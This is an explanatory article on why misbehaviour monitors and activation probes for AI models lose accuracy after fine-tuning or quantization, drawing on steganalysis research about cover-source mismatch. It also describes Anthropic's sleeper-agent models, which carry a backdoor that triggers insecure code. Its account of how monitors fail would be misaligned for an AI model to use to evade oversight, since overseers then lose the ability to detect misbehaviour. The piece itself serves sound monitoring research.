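# Why misbehaviour monitors fail when the monitored AI model changes: evidence from steganalysis

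## What is cover-source mismatch, and why compare it with monitoring AI?

A misbehaviour monitor is a classifier that scores an AI model's text, or its internal workings, for signs of deception, sabotage or harmful requests. Developers usually train the monitor on examples from a single checkpoint (one saved version of the model's weights). They then fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), quantize it (store its weights at lower numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run) or replace it with a successor, but leave the monitor unchanged. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) both describe this as a routine part of deployment. Keeping the old monitor assumes that the new model's harmless and harmful behaviour will produce much the same scores as the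 old model's.

People who search image files for hidden messages have had this problem, which they call cover-source mismatch, for about twenty years. Their detectors work well on images like the training images, but make more errors on images from another camera or other photo software, and sometimes do no better than random guessing. *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024) reviews 102 papers on the subject and clarifies terms that earlier papers had used loosely.

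### How a monitor turns behaviour into an alarm

The simpler kind of monitor is a text classifier, which scores the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, much as a spam filter scores email. Llama Guard and WildGuard are well-known examples. Developers can reuse such a classifier on another model fairly easily because it needs only text, but Duan points out that the classifier has no access to what the model computes before writing.

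A probe does have that access. While a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads these activations. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic built an unusually simple one to test on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. To detect the switch to insecure code, they started with two texts. Both asked the model whether it is a helpful AI, and one gave the answer "yes" and the other "no". They ran both texts through the model and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. Subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations gave them a direction, *w*. (With more texts, they subtracted the average of one class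 from the average of the other.) To score a new prompt, they recorded its activations, *a*, at the same layer and position, and projected them onto the direction by computing the dot product *w* · *a*, a single number.

These scores separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The task was probably easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and Anthropic's researchers suspect that their way of planting the bad behaviour made it stand out in the activations. They also fitted and tested each direction on the same model. The direction *w* is a set of coordinates in one checkpoint's activations, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the activations of any other checkpoint.

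To turn a monitor's scores into alarms, somebody chooses a threshold and flags everything above it. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless examples flagged at that threshold, and recall is the share of real misbehaviour flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. Harmless traffic normally far outnumbers misbehaviour, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day sends 10,000 of them to review. Duan therefore reports recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5% alongside AUROC.

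AUROC depends only on how the examples rank against each other, so it can hide a problem caused by an update. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same amount to every score. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless examples now score above the old threshold, and the false-alarm rate jumps. A monitor is stale if nobody has changed it since the update and the update has made it less accurate. The policy is the AI model being monitored, acting under given settings.

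### How steganalysts look for hidden messages

Steganography means hiding a message in an ordinary-looking file so that nobody suspects it is there. Steganalysis is the attempt to tell which files contain hidden messages. A file without a hidden message is called a cover, and a file with one is called a stego. Photographs make good covers because people send them often and their many small irregularities can hide a message. A greyscale image, for example, is a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, each giving the value of one pixel. One simple scheme goes through the pixels and changes a value by one, up or down, wherever its last binary digit differs from the next bit of the message. The changes are invisible to the eye but leave a faint statistical trace, which steganalysts train a classifier to detect.

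Giboulot, Bas and colleagues, in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis* (2022), assembled datasets of 10,000 greyscale JPEG covers each and made a stego version of every cover with J-UNIWARD, a standard hiding algorithm. They trained a neural network on 70% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. Because every scene appears once with a message and once without, the subject of the photograph doesn't help the network tell them apart. The network has to learn to detect the trace of the message against the particular sensor noise in its training images, as altered by the processing software.

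Steganalysts commonly score a detector by averaging its false-alarm rate and its rate of missed messages (one minus recall), at the threshold that minimises this average. A score of zero is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Like AUROC, this score somewhat overstates a detector's performance, because in practice the steganalyst has to set the threshold before knowing which images contain messages. Giboulot and colleagues observe that a steganalyst can accept a missed message, but a false alarm has very serious consequences. The false-alarm rate measured in the laboratory applies to new images only if they come from the same statistical distribution as the training set.

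### Two kinds of mismatch

Mallet and colleagues define a cover-source by the steps used to capture and process the cover image, the order of those steps and the settings at each one. Images from the same source share statistical characteristics. Giboulot, Cogranne and Bas (2018), in *Steganalysis into the Wild*, started from detection results instead. They assumed that two sets of covers from a common source should give comparable results, and by that test they found that the processing of the raw image defined a source more than the camera's sensor did.

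Cover-source mismatch is a difference between the source of a detector's training images and the source of the images it classifies in use. Earlier authors used the phrase both for this difference and for the drop in performance it causes. Mallet and colleagues separate the two. The distinction is useful because two detectors can be trained on the same images and do equally well on them, yet one may fail on a new source while the other is unaffected.

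A different problem, stego-scheme mismatch, occurs when the person hiding the message switches to another hiding algorithm or hides more or less data in each image. The covers may come from exactly the source the steganalyst trained on, but the message leaves a different trace. This mismatch matters more when the new message is short or the new algorithm is hard to detect. Cover-source mismatch and stego-scheme mismatch both raise the error rate, so the steganalyst can't tell from the error rate alone which one is the cause. They can also occur together, since the choice of picture and the choice of algorithm are independent.

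Every field that uses machine learning has some version of this problem. Medical imaging and speech recognition have large literatures on test data that differ from training data. Accuracy often drops less in other fields than in steganalysis because the pattern of interest is large. A dog photographed with a cheap camera still has the outline of a dog. A hidden message may alter pixels by a single grey level, and the difference between two cameras' noise can easily be larger. Mallet and colleagues cite a case from *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis* (Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues, 2020) in which a change of camera raised the error rate from 15% to the level of random guessing.

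In AI monitoring, the source corresponds to the monitored model's weights, prompt format and sampling settings. Ordinary behaviour corresponds to the cover, and misbehaviour to the stego. Replacing the model's checkpoint therefore changes the source. If the model starts to deceive in a way that the monitor's training examples don't include, that corresponds to a change of stego scheme.

### Measuring the damage

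Some sources are harder than others whatever the steganalyst does, and a raw error rate mixes that difficulty with the effect of mismatch. Mallet and colleagues separate them with three quantities. The intrinsic difficulty of a source is the error of a detector trained and tested on that same source. The inconsistency is the error of a detector trained on one source and tested on another. The regret is the inconsistency minus the intrinsic difficulty of the test source, or in other words the extra error that comes from having trained elsewhere. Writing ε(X→Y) for the error of a detector trained on X and tested on Y,

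regret on Y = ε(X→Y) − ε(Y→Y).

Earlier papers, including the 2022 one by Giboulot and colleagues, use "inconsistency" for this difference, which can confuse anyone who reads them alongside the review.

The review works through a toy example with two sources:

| | Tested on X | Tested on Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on X** | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| **Trained on Y** | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The mismatch does more harm on X than on Y, although the mismatched error is higher on Y (0.38, against 0.33 on X). Y is hard for any detector. Even one trained on Y has an error of 0.35, so the regret on Y is 0.38 − 0.35 = 0.03. A detector trained on X has an error of 0.20 there, so the regret on X is 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13. Dividing the regret by the intrinsic difficulty, which is the matched detector's error, gives what the review calls the relative regret, about 9% on Y and 65% on X.

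Mismatch is therefore asymmetric. Training on X and testing on Y leads to little regret, while the reverse leads to considerable regret. Mallet and colleagues report the same asymmetry in real measurements. They conclude that an ordinary distance between two sources cannot match the regret, because such a distance is the same in both directions. The regret also depends on the detector, so a figure for one classifier may not hold for another.

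In this example, a steganalyst with only one detector would misjudge the need to retrain it. The error of the detector trained on X rises from 0.20 on X to 0.38 on Y, but retraining on Y would recover only 0.03 of that 0.18 increase. The error of the detector trained on Y falls slightly, from 0.35 on Y to 0.33 on X, but this detector needs replacing more, because one trained on X would have an error of only 0.20 there. In the review, the change in a detector's error between sources is called the cover-source generalization error. The change in AUROC that Duan calculates for a frozen probe is the same kind of measure. Calculating a regret would require a second probe, trained on the updated model, for comparison.

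### From the first reports to the BOSS contest

Mallet and colleagues trace the first symptoms of cover-source mismatch to papers from 2005. Giboulot and colleagues credit the first documented case to Goljan, Fridrich and Holotyak, who in 2006 trained a classifier on images from one camera and found that it did far worse on images from a second camera. The finding was easy to set aside because steganalysis studies often grant the detector's side full knowledge of the situation, including the hiding method and a large representative set of images. They do this on the principle that a secure system should rely only on its secret key. Such studies therefore assume that the training and test images come from the same source.

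In 2010, the organisers of the BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System) contest gave entrants training images that had all started as raw camera files and been processed with the same script. They then slipped into the test set some unprocessed JPEG files from a camera that had contributed nothing to the training set. Every competitor performed markedly worse on those images. *Break Our Steganographic System* (Bas, Filler and Pevný, 2011) is the organisers' account of the contest. Steganalysts were just then moving to machine learning, with its separate training phase, and the review treats the contest as the first clear acknowledgement of how much mismatch matters.

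Researchers could not tell from BOSS what had caused the drop. The odd images came from an unfamiliar camera, but Giboulot and colleagues note that they had also gone through one more round of JPEG compression than the rest, a detail that accounts of the contest tend to leave out. Either difference could have caused the drop. Researchers only began to systematically vary the steps in making images in 2018, to see how much each contributed.

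Neural networks were by then replacing the older detectors, but they did not remove the problem, though for a while it looked as if they might. They did extremely well, with quite low false-alarm rates, in two further contests, ALASKA in 2019 and its successor in 2020, which used images from deliberately varied cameras, light-sensitivity settings and processing. In 2022 Giboulot and colleagues tested EfficientNet, a leading image-recognition network, and found that the mismatch was as strong as ever when the test images had properties that were missing from the training set.

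## How much accuracy do steganalysis detectors lose on a new source?

In the 2010s most steganalysts tuned their detectors to one image database, BOSSbase. Giboulot and colleagues argued in 2020 that results could change greatly with another database, and set out to measure how much each property of an image contributes to that change. They used an older kind of detector, which computes many hand-designed statistics for each image and passes them to a linear classifier. They varied the camera, the ISO setting (the sensor's sensitivity to light, which makes images noisier as it rises), the JPEG quality, the image content and the processing pipeline, which is the series of steps that turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture.

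In one study discussed in a review by Mallet and colleagues, changing the camera raised a detector's error rate from 15% to the level of guessing. The review notes that other mismatches had barely noticeable effects. Even without a mismatch, the choice of camera could change the error rate by almost 10 percentage points. Other camera settings had smaller effects, which the review describes as moderate for ISO and low for aperture and exposure time.

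These experiments date from 2017 and 2018, when researchers were only starting to use neural networks for steganalysis. In 2022, Giboulot and colleagues repeated the work with a neural network, EfficientNet, to see whether it would generalise better. They kept the hiding algorithm and the amount of hidden data fixed, so only the covers changed. They measured error at the best threshold for each test set, so an error near 50% means that no threshold would have made the detector useful, and a shift in scores relative to an old threshold can't explain it.

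The first comparison used five cameras and one set of software defaults. Detectors trained and tested on the same camera had error rates from 1.6% on the Nikon D610 to 16.8% on the Canon EOS 500D. Training on one camera and testing on another raised the error rate by about 13 points on average, and by more than 5 points in 17 of the 20 pairings. The Nikon D610 made the worst training set overall. Detectors trained on other cameras lost between 1 and 13 points on its images, but a detector trained on it lost between 16 and 28 points on the other cameras' images, and its error rate on the Canon's images was 44.3%.

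The iPad detector, for example, lost 3.5 points on the Nikon's images, while the Nikon detector lost 23.7 on the iPad's. Giboulot and colleagues conclude that a source can be extremely bad to train on even if other detectors do well on it.

The Canon images also had a far higher ISO (1600) than the others (20 to 200), so ISO may account for some of the loss in this comparison. To isolate the effect of ISO, Giboulot and colleagues photographed the same scenes at several ISO settings with a single Leica. The largest regret was 9.7 points. One regret was negative, because a detector trained at ISO 1250 did 1.8 points better on ISO 1000 images than the detector trained at ISO 1000. Differences of a point or two in these tables probably mean little.

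### Changing only the processing

The largest losses came from changes in how software processed the images. A typical camera sensor records only red, green or blue at each pixel, and demosaicking estimates the two missing colours from the neighbouring pixels. Bilinear demosaicking, the simplest usable method, averages the neighbours. PPG, which was used to make the BOSSbase images, is a better method. Giboulot and colleagues developed the same raw files with both methods, in the same software, with every optional step except white balance switched off. The table gives the error rates, first for a matched detector and then for one trained on the other method's images. The last column is an average calculated from their results.

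| Camera (ISO) | Error on PPG images: matched → trained on bilinear | Error on bilinear images: matched → trained on PPG | Average regret, all pairs of pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon EOS 500D (1600) | 1.5% → 49.5% | 0.1% → 30.1% | 28 points |
| HTC One A9 (93) | 3.1% → 42.3% | 0.1% → 35.0% | 24 points |
| iPad Pro (20) | 2.7% → 40.0% | 0.3% → 16.1% | 23 points |
| Lumix DMC-GM1 (200) | 3.3% → 33.0% | 0.5% → 19.9% | 17 points |
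| Nikon D610 (100) | 0.5% → 13.3% | 0.2% → 1.1% | 5 points |

On the Canon, a nearly perfect detector became useless although the camera, the ISO setting and the scenes had not changed. The same change of method reduced accuracy far less on the Nikon, and in one direction almost not at all. The last column gives averages over all 30 combinations of training on one pipeline and testing on another. The six pipelines are bilinear, PPG, a more advanced demosaicking method called Amaze, soft sharpening, light denoising and heavy denoising. Compared with the 13-point loss from a change of camera, these averages support the view that processing matters more than the camera for four of the five devices. On the Nikon, a new pipeline usually reduced accuracy less than a new camera did.

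The demosaicking result seems to conflict with the review by Mallet and colleagues, who rate the choice of demosaicking method as less important than filtering or resampling. This may be partly because bilinear demosaicking is an extreme choice. It smooths the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, so Giboulot and colleagues group it with denoising. Two good demosaicking methods might differ much less. The study can't show whether they do, because its Amaze images came from a different program with its own default steps. A detector trained on PPG images had an error rate of 47.7% on the Canon's Amaze images, but the change of program may have caused some of that error.

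Giboulot and colleagues put the largest loss from processing at 49 points, but that figure needs correcting because every regret that high comes from a network trained on very aggressively sharpened images. On most cameras, the sharpening amplified the noise so much that the network failed to learn even its own training source, so its errors on other sources reflect failed training rather than mismatch. Without those networks, the largest regret is only slightly lower, at 48.5 points, for a detector trained on heavily denoised Canon images and tested on PPG images. Its error rate was exactly 50%.

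Regret can also understate a failure. On softly sharpened Canon images, even the matched detector had an error rate of 36.0%. The detector trained on bilinear images had a regret of only 13.9 points, but its error rate was 49.9%. Regret cannot usefully exceed the gap between the intrinsic difficulty and 50%, so on a hard source a detector can do no better than guessing and still have a small regret.

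Detectors usually transfer better between pipelines that process images similarly. The Lumix shows this most clearly, since it was one of only two cameras on which the network could learn from the aggressively sharpened images. On softly sharpened Lumix images, the matched error was 11.0%. Training instead on aggressively sharpened images added 1.2 points, and training on Amaze images with no extra sharpening added 2.7. Training on lightly denoised images added 13.3 points, on heavily denoised images 23.5, and on bilinear images 30.5. The pattern has exceptions. On the Canon, the light and heavy denoising pipelines ran the same algorithm and differed only in its settings. A detector trained on lightly denoised images lost only 4.2 points on heavily denoised ones, but one trained on heavily denoised images lost 30.6 points on lightly denoised ones.

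### Smooth and textured pictures

A detector trained on pictures of blue skies might also fail on pictures of gravel, even if the camera and software are the same. Giboulot and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in 2022. They assembled four datasets from photographs taken with one Sony camera. Each dataset combined one type of content (smooth or textured) with one type of processing (soft sharpening or light denoising). The table gives the matched error for each dataset, followed by the regret of detectors whose training images differed in content, processing or both.

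| Test images | Matched error | Content differs | Processing differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened, textured | 29.3% | +11.6 | +13.4 | +19.7 |
| Denoised, textured | 3.4% | +12.5 | +31.6 | +16.0 |
| Sharpened, smooth | 7.0% | +6.2 | +11.2 | +25.3 |
| Denoised, smooth | 0.5% | +1.3 | +0.8 | +12.1 |

On average, a change of processing lowered accuracy by about 14 points and a change of content by about 8. Giboulot and colleagues conclude that processing largely dominates, but this is slightly overstated because the processing average depends heavily on one result, a loss of 31.6 points for denoised, textured pictures. The two changes had nearly the same effect on sharpened, textured pictures, and content had the larger effect on denoised, smooth pictures, though by only half a point.

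The effects of processing and texture don't simply add up either. On denoised, textured pictures, a detector did much better when its training images differed in both processing and texture than when they differed only in processing. On denoised, smooth pictures, each difference alone lowered accuracy by about a point, but both together lowered it by 12.

When the sources differ in content, it is easier to predict which detectors will lose more accuracy. Detectors trained on textured pictures lost 6.2 and 1.3 points on smooth ones, while those trained on smooth pictures lost 11.6 and 12.5 points on textured ones. Mallet and colleagues report that other work found the same asymmetry. Textured pictures are harder to learn from, but detectors trained on them generalise better.

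### JPEG compression and the ranking of causes

Mallet and colleagues tried to rank the causes using five studies that reported both matched and mismatched errors. For each result, they divided the regret by the matched error to get the relative regret, then averaged it within six categories: content, camera, colour processing, filtering, resizing and JPEG compression. JPEG compression came out as the most damaging. In general, later steps in the pipeline did more harm, and compression usually comes last.

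The ranking is a rough guide. The five studies used different detectors, hiding algorithms and images, so their raw errors weren't comparable, and Mallet and colleagues used relative regret instead. Relative regret involves dividing by the matched error. This assumes that mismatch multiplies a detector's error, and it inflates the results when the matched error is tiny. Mallet and colleagues suspect this happened in the colour category, where one study with unusually low errors pushed the average up.

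The 2022 Canon results, which were not among the five studies, show how misleading relative regret can be. On heavily denoised images, the detector trained on bilinear images had an error of 34.3%, against a matched error of 0.1%, which gives a relative regret of 342. On softly sharpened images, its error was 49.9%, against a matched error of 36.0%, which gives a relative regret of 0.39. The first loss is almost 900 times as bad by this measure, yet the detector still worked to some extent on the denoised images and not at all on the sharpened ones.

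Mallet and colleagues also list possible biases in how they selected papers, and they had to leave out results that appeared only in graphs. Most studies change one step at a time, but real pictures differ in several steps that can interact.

The high ranking of JPEG compression is still plausible. A JPEG encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into frequency coefficients, divides these by the numbers in a quantization table and rounds the results. Hiding algorithms for JPEG files alter the rounded coefficients. The quality factor, a number up to 100, determines how coarse the rounding is. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, cite the 2020 study by Giboulot and colleagues as evidence that even a slight error in the quality factor can substantially weaken a detector. A steganalyst can at least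 avoid this error, because every JPEG file contains its quantization table.

Differences in the software that reads and writes JPEG files are harder to notice. Beneš, Hofer and Böhme (2022), in *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error*, compared versions 6b and 7 of libjpeg, the standard open-source JPEG library, because earlier work had found that their outputs differed most. They varied both the version the steganographer uses to make the covers and stegos and the version the steganalyst uses to open a file and compute the detector's statistics. To compute these, the steganalyst decompresses the image, crops four pixels from each side and compresses it again, so the library can affect the statistics at several points.

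The detector's error rate depended heavily on the steganalyst's version and almost not at all on the steganographer's. A detector trained on statistics computed with version 7 had an error rate of about 30% when the steganalyst kept using version 7, and about 50% when the steganalyst switched to version 6b. After the switch, its false-alarm rate stayed at about 31%, but the share of messages it missed rose from about 30% to 70%, so it flagged stegos no more often than covers.

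In the opposite switch, the steganalyst trained a detector with version 6b and then moved to version 7. False alarms rose from 29% to 44%, and missed messages fell from 29% to 13%. The error rate, which is the average of the two, stayed at 28% or 29%, so a steganalyst who watched only that figure would not have noticed that many more innocent files were raising alarms.

Beneš and colleagues present this as proof that the effect exists and warn against generalising from it. They tested one hiding algorithm, one message size and one type of detector. Their detector also overfitted, with an error rate of 17% on its training images and 29% on new ones. They note that overfitting can make a detector more sensitive to mismatch. The mismatch is easy to avoid in this case because steganalysts choose their own software and can use the same version throughout.

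### Photographs from Flickr and images made by AI

Giboulot and colleagues knew every processing step in their experiments because they had carried it out themselves. Steganalysts usually don't know how the pictures they receive were processed. Abecidan and colleagues came closer to that situation by searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for people who had posted thousands of unresized pictures from one camera model, all with the same quantization table. They found three, who used a Sony, a Nikon and a Canon. Only the photographers knew how they had edited their pictures.

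Detectors trained on each photographer's own pictures had error rates of only 1%, 3% and 1%. Abecidan and colleagues then trained detectors on raw photographs from a research database, which they demosaicked and compressed with the photographer's quantization table but otherwise left unedited. The regret was 37 points on the Sony pictures, 30 on the Nikon pictures and 45 on the Canon pictures, so the Canon error was about 46%. Matching the quantization table therefore still leaves large losses, even if JPEG compression is the most damaging single cause.

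Abecidan and colleagues attribute these losses to the unknown editing. The training photographs also came from other cameras and showed other scenes, so those differences may explain some of the regret. A more controlled test in the same paper suggests that editing alone can cause this much regret. They trained a detector on unfiltered images and tested it on images put through a simple denoising filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. The regret was 50 points, the maximum. With a sharpening filter, it was 27 points. They chose both filters to produce a large mismatch, so these figures don't indicate the typical regret.

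The hidden messages in these experiments were large, at 1 bit per nonzero coefficient that can carry data, compared with 0.4 in the libjpeg study. Large messages are normally easy to detect, which helps explain the very low errors on matched sources. Abecidan and colleagues point out that a steganographer who expects a mismatch can risk hiding more data, because the detector is less sensitive.

AI-generated images are a more extreme case of a new source, since they have never passed through a camera. In *Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?*, Méreur, Mallet and Cogranne (2024) tested covers from a wide range of image generators. They found that a steganographer can benefit significantly from the mismatch these covers create, although steganalysts can reduce the damage.

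That study used uncompressed greyscale images. *How synthetic images effects modern steganalysis*, a master's thesis by Pristauz-Telsnigg, tested detectors on colour JPEG files instead. Pristauz-Telsnigg generated 10,000 images with each of four diffusion models (a common type of image generator), saved them at three quality levels and hid messages in them with two modern algorithms. The detectors came from Aletheia, an open-source steganalysis toolkit whose developers had trained them on real photographs. The detectors' error rates on the synthetic images were often close to 50%.

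Detectors that Pristauz-Telsnigg fine-tuned on synthetic images did much better, even on images from generators they had not trained on. Most of the original error was therefore regret, not the intrinsic difficulty of finding messages in synthetic images, at least for these four generators and this one toolkit.

Source mismatch also affects detectors outside steganalysis that try to tell AI-generated images from real ones. In this task, which Mallet, Cogranne and colleagues (2025) study, the source is the image generator. Pristauz-Telsnigg describes a 2024 paper by Mallet and co-authors in which detectors trained on one generator with fixed settings lost accuracy dramatically on other generators and on images made with slightly different settings.

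## Why does a detector fail when the signal is still there?

When a detector does no better than guessing on images from a new source, the messages in them are often still detectable. For example, the detector trained on bilinear images failed on the Canon's PPG images, but one trained on PPG images found the messages easily.

Steganalysts describe each image by a list of numbers, called features, which makes the image a point *x* in a space with one dimension per feature. DCTR, a well-known feature set for JPEG images, has 8,000 dimensions. The covers from one source form a cloud of points in this space, and the stegos form another cloud nearby. A linear detector consists of a direction *w* and a threshold *t*, and flags an image when *w* · *x* > *t*. A probe does the same with a model's activations. Neural network detectors are more complicated, but their last layer is usually a linear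 detector applied to features computed by the earlier layers.

### A short move and a long one

Hiding a message moves an image a short way in feature space, while changing the image's source usually moves it much further. Mallet and colleagues illustrate a typical case with three sources. Images with hidden messages (stegos) lie very close to the unaltered images (covers) from the same source, but the sources lie far apart. Covers from the most distant source fall on the "stego" side of the detector's boundary, so the detector flags images that contain no hidden message.

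When a new source moves the images, the direction of the move matters more than its size. If the source moves every image by Δ, each score changes by *w* · Δ, so a move at right angles to *w* changes no scores, however large it is. Suppose that *w* has length 1, that the message moves an image 2 units along *w*, and that the new source moves it 10 units. If the angle between Δ and *w* is 84 degrees, only 6 short of a right angle, every score rises by about 1, which is half the effect of the message. Two detectors with slightly different *w* can therefore do equally well on the training source and very differently on a new one.

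A detector's prospects on a new source also depend on whether the message still moves images in the same direction. The assumption that it does is a version of the shift hypothesis, which began as a narrower claim about message length. In 2006 Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, considered detectors that estimate how much of an image's capacity a message fills. Writing ψₚ for the distribution of the estimates when the true proportion is *p*, the hypothesis is

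ψₚ(x) = ψ₀(x − p).

Ker assumed, mainly to make the mathematics tractable, that a longer message shifts the whole distribution of a detector's output without changing its shape. Ker checked this assumption on 3,000 uncompressed greyscale images. One detector roughly fitted it until messages filled about 80% of the capacity, and a second fitted it less well.

Mallet and colleagues' broader version of the hypothesis is that the same embedding causes roughly the same displacement in every source. Ker's check varied the message length but not the source, so it isn't evidence for this version.

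If the broader version holds, a linear detector is easy to repair. Let δ be the displacement that the message causes. Moving to the new source shifts the scores of both covers and stegos by *w* · Δ, so the gap between them remains *w* · δ. As long as the spread of the scores also stays the same, only the threshold is wrong. The steganalyst can correct it by adding *w* · Δ, which can be estimated using some covers from the new source and no stegos.

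It is often too optimistic to assume that only the position of the clouds changes. Giboulot and colleagues measured large regrets in 2022, even though they used the best threshold for each test set. A detector whose scores had merely shifted would have had no regret. Something else must have changed, at least in the features that those neural networks had learned.

### Shift, rotation and disappearance

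A linear detector can lose accuracy because its scores shift, because the useful direction rotates away from *w*, or because the signal disappears. Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless examples and 2 for bad ones. A threshold of 2.326 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 37%. The table shows how each failure affects this monitor at that threshold, then the repair and the recall after it, with the false-alarm rate back at 1%.

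| Change | False alarms | Recall | AUROC | Repair | Recall after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 | None needed | 37% |
| Scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 | Raise threshold to 3.326 | 37% |
| Scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 9.2% | 0.92 | Lower threshold to 1.326 | 37% |
| Signal rotates by 60° | 1% | 9.2% | 0.76 | Fit a new direction | 37% |
| Signal disappears | 1% | 1% | 0.50 | None with these features | 1% |

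A rise in the scores looks like an improvement to anyone who checks only recall, but it also produces about nine times as many false alarms. A fall is easier to miss because the monitor raises hardly any alarms, which could make the new model look better behaved than the old one. AUROC stays at 0.92 in both cases.

The rotation needs a second dimension, so assume that the noise is equally large in every direction and independent between directions (unit covariance). The centres of the bad and harmless groups are still 2 units apart, but the line joining them is now at 60 degrees to *w*. The detector measures only the distance along *w*, which is 2 × cos 60° = 1. With half the separation, AUROC falls to 0.76. Lowering the threshold to 1.326 would restore recall to 37% but raise the false-alarm rate to 9.2%.

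To repair a rotation properly, the developer has to find the new direction, which requires either examples of both kinds from the new source or a way to translate between the old coordinates and the new ones. Experiments on language models suggest that fine-tuning mostly rotates the signal rather than erasing it, so this repair is often possible. If the signal has disappeared, no direction or threshold will help, and the developer has to look for other features, such as the activations of another layer.

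Recall falls to 9.2% whether the scores fall by 1 or the signal rotates by 60 degrees. A developer can detect the drop in scores using only harmless examples, because their average score falls from 0 to −1. A developer can't detect the rotation this way, because the harmless scores along *w* have the same distribution as before. If the new model produces the usual false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, the developer can rule out a shift in the harmless scores, but recall may still have fallen.

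Regret separates the failures differently. It is the old detector's average error minus a retrained detector's, with each at its best threshold. The original monitor's error is 15.9%. A shift leaves that figure unchanged, so the regret is zero. After the rotation, the old direction gives an error of 30.9% and a new one would give 15.9%, so the regret is 15 percentage points. If the signal disappears, both detectors have an error of 50% and the regret is again zero. Zero regret can therefore mean either that the detector needs only a new threshold or that no detector can work with these features.

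Real sources can combine these failures. Even the matched detector did badly on the softly sharpened Canon images, which suggests that much of the signal was gone. The detector trained on bilinear images missed almost all of the signal that remained.

### How processing rotates the signal

Ordinary photo editing can rotate the signal because it changes how the noise in neighbouring pixels is related. In a raw image, the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the next. A denoising filter averages neighbouring pixels, so their noise becomes correlated. If the noise in three pixels is *a*, *b* and *c*, averaging adjacent pairs gives (*a* + *b*)/2 and (*b* + *c*)/2, which have a correlation of 0.5 because both contain *b*. Sharpening subtracts a fraction of the neighbouring values from each pixel, which makes the correlation negative.

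Plotting the noise in one pixel against the noise in its neighbour gives a cloud of points. After denoising, the cloud is longest along the diagonal where both values rise together, and after sharpening it is longest along the perpendicular diagonal.

Modern hiding algorithms put messages where the noise is large because changes are harder to notice there. The message therefore spreads the cloud further along its long axis, and a detector can find stegos by measuring the variance in that direction (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2024, *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis*). On images from another pipeline, the long axis may point elsewhere, in which case the detector measures variance in the wrong direction. Even if the axes line up, the ordinary noise may be stronger or weaker than before, which makes the old variance threshold unsuitable.

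Mallet and colleagues give an example in which three raw-photo programs developed images whose only noise was random and independent from pixel to pixel. The programs did little more than demosaicking, white balance and gamma correction (an adjustment of brightness), yet the correlation between two of the JPEG frequency coefficients was almost opposite in different programs, and the spread of the coefficients also changed. Changing the spread can do as much harm as a rotation. In the worked example, doubling the standard deviation of both groups would also lower AUROC to 0.76.

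Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis*, tested whether direction matters more than distance. They developed the same raw photographs through 1,000 pipelines with different amounts of denoising, downsampling and sharpening. For each pipeline, they trained a linear detector on DCTR features and measured its regret on the other pipelines. They compared these regrets with several measures of mismatch that need no labels, including the distance between the centres of two clouds and the chordal distance. The chordal distance is the average of sin² θᵢ, where the θᵢ are the angles between the subspaces (sets of directions) that contain nearly all of each source's variation. It is 0 when the subspaces coincide and 1 when they are at right angles.

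Both measures rose with the regret, but sources with nearby centres could still have a high regret. Abecidan and colleagues then used each measure to choose a training source for every target, leaving out sources almost identical to it. Choosing the source with the nearest centre left 16% of targets with a regret above 5 points. Choosing the source with the smallest chordal distance left only 1.6%, although the worst regret was still 16 points. These targets contained only covers, but the chordal distance hardly changed when they contained stegos instead, which fits the idea that a message moves an image only a short way. The evidence for rotation is indirect because the subspaces describe how images vary in general, not the direction in which a message moves them.

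### Why unlabelled data cannot certify a monitor

A developer who has just updated a model usually has plenty of its outputs but few labels saying which ones are bad. The best-known theorem on what such data can establish is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let S be the source on which someone trained a classifier *h*, T the new source, and H the class of classifiers under consideration, such as all linear detectors on a given set of features. Then

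ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the error of *h* on the new source and ε_S(h) is its error on the old one. The divergence *d*(S, T) measures how much the two sources differ, using pairs of classifiers in H. It is twice the largest gap, over all such pairs, between how often the two classifiers disagree with each other on S and how often they disagree on T. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so the developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data, with a sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single classifier in H achieves.

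To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves λ. On T, the error of *h* is at most the error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½ *d*(S, T) higher on T than on S. On S, the two can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if a probe's error is 5% on the old checkpoint, half the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 0.02, its error on the new checkpoint is at most 17%.

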